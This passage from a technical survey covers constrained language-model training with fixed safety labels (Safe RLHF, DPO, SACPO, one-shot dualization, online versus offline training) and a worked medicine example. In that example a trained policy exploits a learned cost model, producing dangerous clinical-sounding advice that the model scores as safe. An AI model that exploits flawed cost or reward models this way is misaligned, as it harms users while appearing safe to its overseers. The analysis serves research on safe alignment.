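The correction requires the labeller's error rates. Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of examples that have both a trusted human label and the judge's label, and they make the limit stricter to allow for error in the estimates. Suppose the cart's log caught half of 20 episodes that trusted labels mark as unsafe. At δ = 0.1, the selection would have to appear less than about 9% unsafe, rather than 12.5%, however many labels the log provides. If nobody can supply trusted labels any more, the learner has to assume error rates, and the guarantee depends on that assumption.

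Similar problems arise in conformal prediction, a related technique that uses labelled data to attach guarantees to a model's predictions. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) proves that wrong calibration labels can make the true coverage higher or lower than the stated level. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) left open whether more general risk-control methods are robust to such errors.

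### Using labels that are already in the log

The procedure needs no new labels if the log already contains labels for a random sample of the episodes and those labels were not used to train the score.

The test can be badly wrong if the sample is not random. Suppose half the trips in the selection are daytime trips, of which 10% are unsafe, and half are night trips, of which 60% are unsafe. The true unsafe share is 35%. If an inspector labelled only daytime trips, about 10% of the labelled trips would be unsafe, and the selection would have an 82% chance of passing. Old incident reports have the same problem, because someone chose which trips to write up.

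Training on the labels invalidates the test in another way. A network that has memorised the 200 labels can give a low score to every episode marked unsafe. The labelled episodes left in the selection are then all safe, and the selection passes regardless of what the unlabelled episodes contain. Training on comparisons from the same log does not cause this problem, as long as the choice of test episodes did not influence the score.

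The method can still be used on a log with random labels but no comparisons if the user splits the labels between training a classifier and running the test. Haroon and Fleming used 100 labels for each. This version issued certificates in 9% of runs, compared with 11% for the version with comparisons and 200 test labels, and its policies were equally safe. With 400 labels in total, the rate rose to 24%. If every episode already has a correct label, the user can count the unsafe ones and does not need the test.

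Final labels also limit how many times the user can run the test. After a refusal, the user could train a new score and test it on the same 200 episodes, but *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns against reusing a test set like this, since each new attempt can depend on the results of the last. If a labeller were still available, the user could test each new score on a fresh sample. Otherwise, the user can plan the attempts in advance and divide δ among them. With five planned scores, each gets δ = 0.02, so a selection with 30 labels passes only if at most two of the labelled episodes are unsafe. A selection that is actually 10% unsafe then passes any one attempt 41% of the time, half as often as before.

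## Fixed safety labels in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and the model gives each possible response a probability π(y | x). An episode usually has a single step, so the goal in the CMDP is to produce responses with a high average reward (helpfulness) while keeping the average cost (harm) within a budget. People supply both signals by labelling responses.

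A language model can write a million responses without anyone reading them, but having people judge whether those responses are harmful is expensive. Once the labellers have gone, a developer can still generate unlimited new episodes, so a learned cost model has to judge them instead.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then trains the language model to score well on it. A single comparison mixes helpfulness with safety, and *Suan* (2026) notes that users can prefer responses with harmful content. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by having crowdworkers mark each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between labellers was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for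 safety, compared with 62% for a single overall ranking.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model c learns from the harm rankings and the safe-or-harmful labels together, with the loss

L = −log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂c(y₂)),

where y₁ is the more harmful response of a pair, s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term ranks the responses. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the score a level that rankings alone cannot provide.

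Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Since that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they instead required the average cost to be at most zero and used PPO-Lagrangian to adjust λ. A model can meet this constraint and still give harmful responses. For example, if it gives harmful responses with a cost of 4 to one prompt in five, and safe responses with a cost of −2 to the rest, its average cost is −0.8.

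Researchers ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters. In each round, crowdworkers labelled new responses from the current model. From the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

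This result depended on continued labelling. The first round's cost model classified 95.6% of its test responses correctly, but the second round's was right on only 84.5%, even though it had trained on new labels. Harm apparently became harder to recognise as the language model improved and the prompts got more difficult. A developer with only the first round's labels could not have discovered this.

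### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Safe RLHF and its successors penalise the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The full problem is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ b.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the new model's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given λ, the solution is

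π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

The new model is therefore a reweighted version of the reference, and the penalty is a form of conservatism. A response that the reference never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. If r − λc varies by at most W, no response can become more than exp(W/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. When the reference model also generated the labelled responses, this bound limits the concentrability coefficient C, and therefore the damage from label errors, which can be as large as Cη.

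The limit is loose at common settings. Under the usual model of preferences, a response that labellers prefer 73% of the time scores 1 point higher than its rival. The solution multiplies the odds of the preferred response over its rival by 2.7 when β = 1, and by 22,000 when β = 0.1, a value used in several experiments below.

KL divergence is also an average, so a rare response can become common while adding little to it. Suppose the reference model gives a dangerous answer twice in a million responses. A model that gives this answer 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of just under 1. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measured divergences of 45 and 69 in two models after ordinary preference training on short summaries. They conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak to replace explicit pessimism, which can work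 with data that cover only an optimal policy. However, they consider the existing algorithm with explicit pessimism too computationally demanding for language models.

The KL penalty also doesn't depend on the number of labels. A pessimistic margin is wide where labels are few, but the KL penalty measures only how far the model is from the reference. The model can therefore keep giving a response that the reference often gives, without penalty, even if nobody has labelled a response like it.

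### One pass over fixed labels

Safe RLHF has to update the language model and λ together, which is slow and often unstable. *BSO* (2026) describes several methods that avoid this by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO reverses the formula for the solution. If the score determines the policy, then the policy also reveals the score, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The language model can therefore learn from recorded pairs directly, with the loss

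L = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) add harm labels to this scheme in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so reweighting the reference by r and then by −λc gives the same policy as doing both at once. Their method, SACPO, therefore trains on the helpfulness labels first, then uses the resulting policy as the new reference and trains on the harm labels with a penalty of β/λ. The two steps can use different prompts and even different kinds of labels.

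Neither loss includes the budget. Wachi and colleagues instead try a range of values for β/λ, or average the weights of a helpful model and an overly cautious one, and compare the results. With GPT-4 as the judge, several SACPO models beat the original Alpaca model more often than Safe RLHF's models did, on both helpfulness and safety. They used data comparable to Safe RLHF's first round. The safety test had only 83 prompts, so a win rate of 80% would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The win rates also don't establish how often the SACPO models are harmful, only how often they beat a model that is harmful about half the time.

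Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, calculate λ before training. Written with costs, their method finds the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref} exp( (r − λ(c − b)) / β ) ].

The slope of D at each λ is the budget minus the predicted cost of the policy for that λ. If the constraint is binding, D is lowest where the predicted cost equals the budget. The inner average needs only responses from the reference model, so one batch of samples is enough for every λ. The calculation is importance sampling with one ratio per response. One DPO run then trains the language model on pairs relabelled according to r − λc.

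Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, λ tended to be too high, especially for strict constraints.

The budget is a required improvement over the reference model, so a second version of the method, PECAN, needs only differences between scores and can work without separate reward and cost models. It gets these differences from two language models, one trained with DPO on helpfulness and the other on harm. PECAN did slightly worse than the main version because the models' probabilities were poor indicators of the true preferences.

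Dai and colleagues reported that no fixed weight on cost worked as well as an adjustable λ. However, they tried only seven weights between 0.01 and 100, and in theory, a fixed weight is guaranteed to give the constrained solution only if it is the correct one.

### A kind of harm that nobody labelled

Suppose a chat model answers questions about medicines. A harmful response has a cost of 1, any other response has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.05. The labelled set contains reckless advice in casual language, marked harmful, and careful advice in a clinical tone, marked safe. It contains no dangerous advice in a clinical tone, such as a wrong dose presented as a guideline. The cost model has to extrapolate to such advice, and because it associates a clinical tone with safety, it predicts no harm.

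| Kind of response | Share under reference | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful advice | 49% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reckless advice, casual tone | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous advice, clinical tone | 1% | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The next table gives the exact solution of the constrained problem for three strengths of the penalty.

| β | λ | Predicted harm | Dangerous advice, clinical tone | Actual harm |
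|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 5% | 12% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 5% | 50% | 55% |

All three models meet the budget according to the cost model. The reference model was harmful 21% of the time, and training under a safety constraint at β = 0.25 more than doubles that rate. Raising λ would not help, because it suppresses only the reckless advice. Raising β does help, but it lowers the average reward from 1.49 at β = 0.25 to 0.87 at β = 1.

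A labeller who read ten random responses at β = 0.25 would almost certainly find dangerous advice in a clinical tone, and the next round of labels could correct the cost model. Without a labeller, the cost model will score all such responses as safe, however many the developer generates.

### Online and offline training from the same labels

"Online" has two meanings in research on language models. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), online training adds newly labelled pairs in every round. In the comparisons below, the model writes new responses during training, but a reward or preference model trained on the original labels evaluates them. Offline methods such as DPO use the same final labels but train only on the recorded pairs.

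The difference matters because DPO applies its penalty only to recorded responses. Suppose the reference model gives each of two recorded responses half the time and never gives a third, and labellers like the first two equally. A trained model that gives the three responses 40%, 40% and 20% of the time has the same DPO loss as the reference, because both recorded responses are less likely by the same factor. But its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, and if the third response is harmful, a fifth of the trained model's output is harmful.

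Song and colleagues use a similar three-response example to prove that DPO can fail unless the data cover every policy. For online training with a bounded reward model, they prove that it is enough for the data to cover the policies near the reference policy. Both results concern reward rather than a cost budget.

A real network generalises from recorded responses, so it has less freedom than in the example. Even so, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely during training, especially offline. Song and colleagues show that this can help if the probability moves to a better response outside the dataset, but the labels do not guarantee that such a response is safe.

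Tang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on four datasets, including one of harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They relabelled every pair with a large "golden" preference model in place of human labellers. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training fitted a smaller preference model to them and used it to compare new responses. Both used the same loss function.

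At equal divergence from the reference, online training generally won more comparisons, as judged by the golden model. Its best result was higher on all four datasets, though by less on harmlessness. With both methods, performance rose and then fell as the model moved further from the reference. The smaller preference model also became less accurate on new responses as the policy moved away from the labelled ones, much as in the experiment where Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start.

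Better coverage of responses did not explain the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them, but this brought little improvement except on one chat dataset. Pairs written by the best online models did not help much either. Offline training did improve when the responses were similar to those of the starting model. These findings are compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem, because the responses from one online run still do not cover every policy.

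A developer with final labels can still use new responses to enforce the penalty, because calculating KL doesn't require labels. HyPO, a method by Song and colleagues, applies the DPO loss to recorded pairs and calculates KL on newly generated responses. On the summarisation task, it reduced the divergence from 45 to 27 for a smaller model and raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. For a larger model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO would prevent the failure in the three-response example but not the one in the medicine example, where the reference model already gives the dangerous advice.

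### Learned cost and actual harm

Many claims that a language model meets its safety constraint concern only the learned cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes Safe RLHF's constraint in terms of the trained cost model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, estimates the current policy's cost from a moving average of the cost model's output. Errors in the cost model therefore affect the constraint itself.

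Fixed labels can affect the evaluation too. *BeaverTails* (2023) uses a static cost model to compare costs before and after training. Huang and colleagues found that their method predicted the safety improvement of trained models well, but they used Safe RLHF's cost model as the ground truth. In the medicine example, the same kind of test would show 5% harm at every β.

Safe RLHF's figure of 2.45% is better evidence of actual harm because people judged the new responses, although it applies only to the evaluation prompts. A developer without labellers cannot obtain such a figure. GPT-4 can judge the responses instead, but without people to check its judgements, the developer cannot know how often it misses an unfamiliar kind of harm.

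Two theorems bound the true cost. Huang and colleagues prove that the constraint violation is at most of order ε, where ε measures the cost model's error on pairs of responses from the reference model. In the medicine example, ε is about 0.14 at every β, but the excess over the budget grows from 4 to 50 percentage points as β falls, so the constant that the theorem leaves out must depend on β. The developer also has to estimate ε from labelled responses, and the estimate is zero if none of them contains dangerous advice in a clinical tone.

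Wachi and colleagues assume that the true cost is a linear function of known features, so labels on some responses determine the cost of others. If a policy's estimated cost meets the budget, their bound on how far its true cost exceeds the budget contains a factor of exp(2Γ/β), where Γ combines the uncertainty about reward, cost and λ. At β = 0.1, this factor is 7.4 for Γ = 0.1 and 22,000 for Γ = 0.5. If a combination of features were missing from the labels, the uncertainty about it would be large, and so would the bound. A large bound would be a useful warning, but SACPO does not calculate the bound during training.

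*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the Seldonian approach from the insulin study to language models. If the candidate model fails the safety test, the user can go back to the original model. When the labels are final, people can't judge the candidate's new responses, so a learned cost model would have to score them. The stated confidence would then account for the limited sample but not for the cost model's errors. In the medicine example, a test with a 6% limit and enough responses would approve the model even though 17% of its responses are harmful.

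*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other recent methods that change how the constraint works. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. This could prevent very safe scores from offsetting harmful ones, but RAD still needs a cost model that detects the harm.

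Labels can also be wrong. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the probability behind each preference label may be off by up to a fixed amount ρ, and optimizes for the worst case within that limit. Suppose labellers choose the dangerous clinical advice as the safer response 80% of the time, when the correct figure is 10%. Then ρ must be at least 0.7 for every comparison, including those they judged correctly, and with ρ that large the labels provide very little information. The method also compares responses from the current policy during training, so it does not apply directly to a fixed set of labelled pairs.
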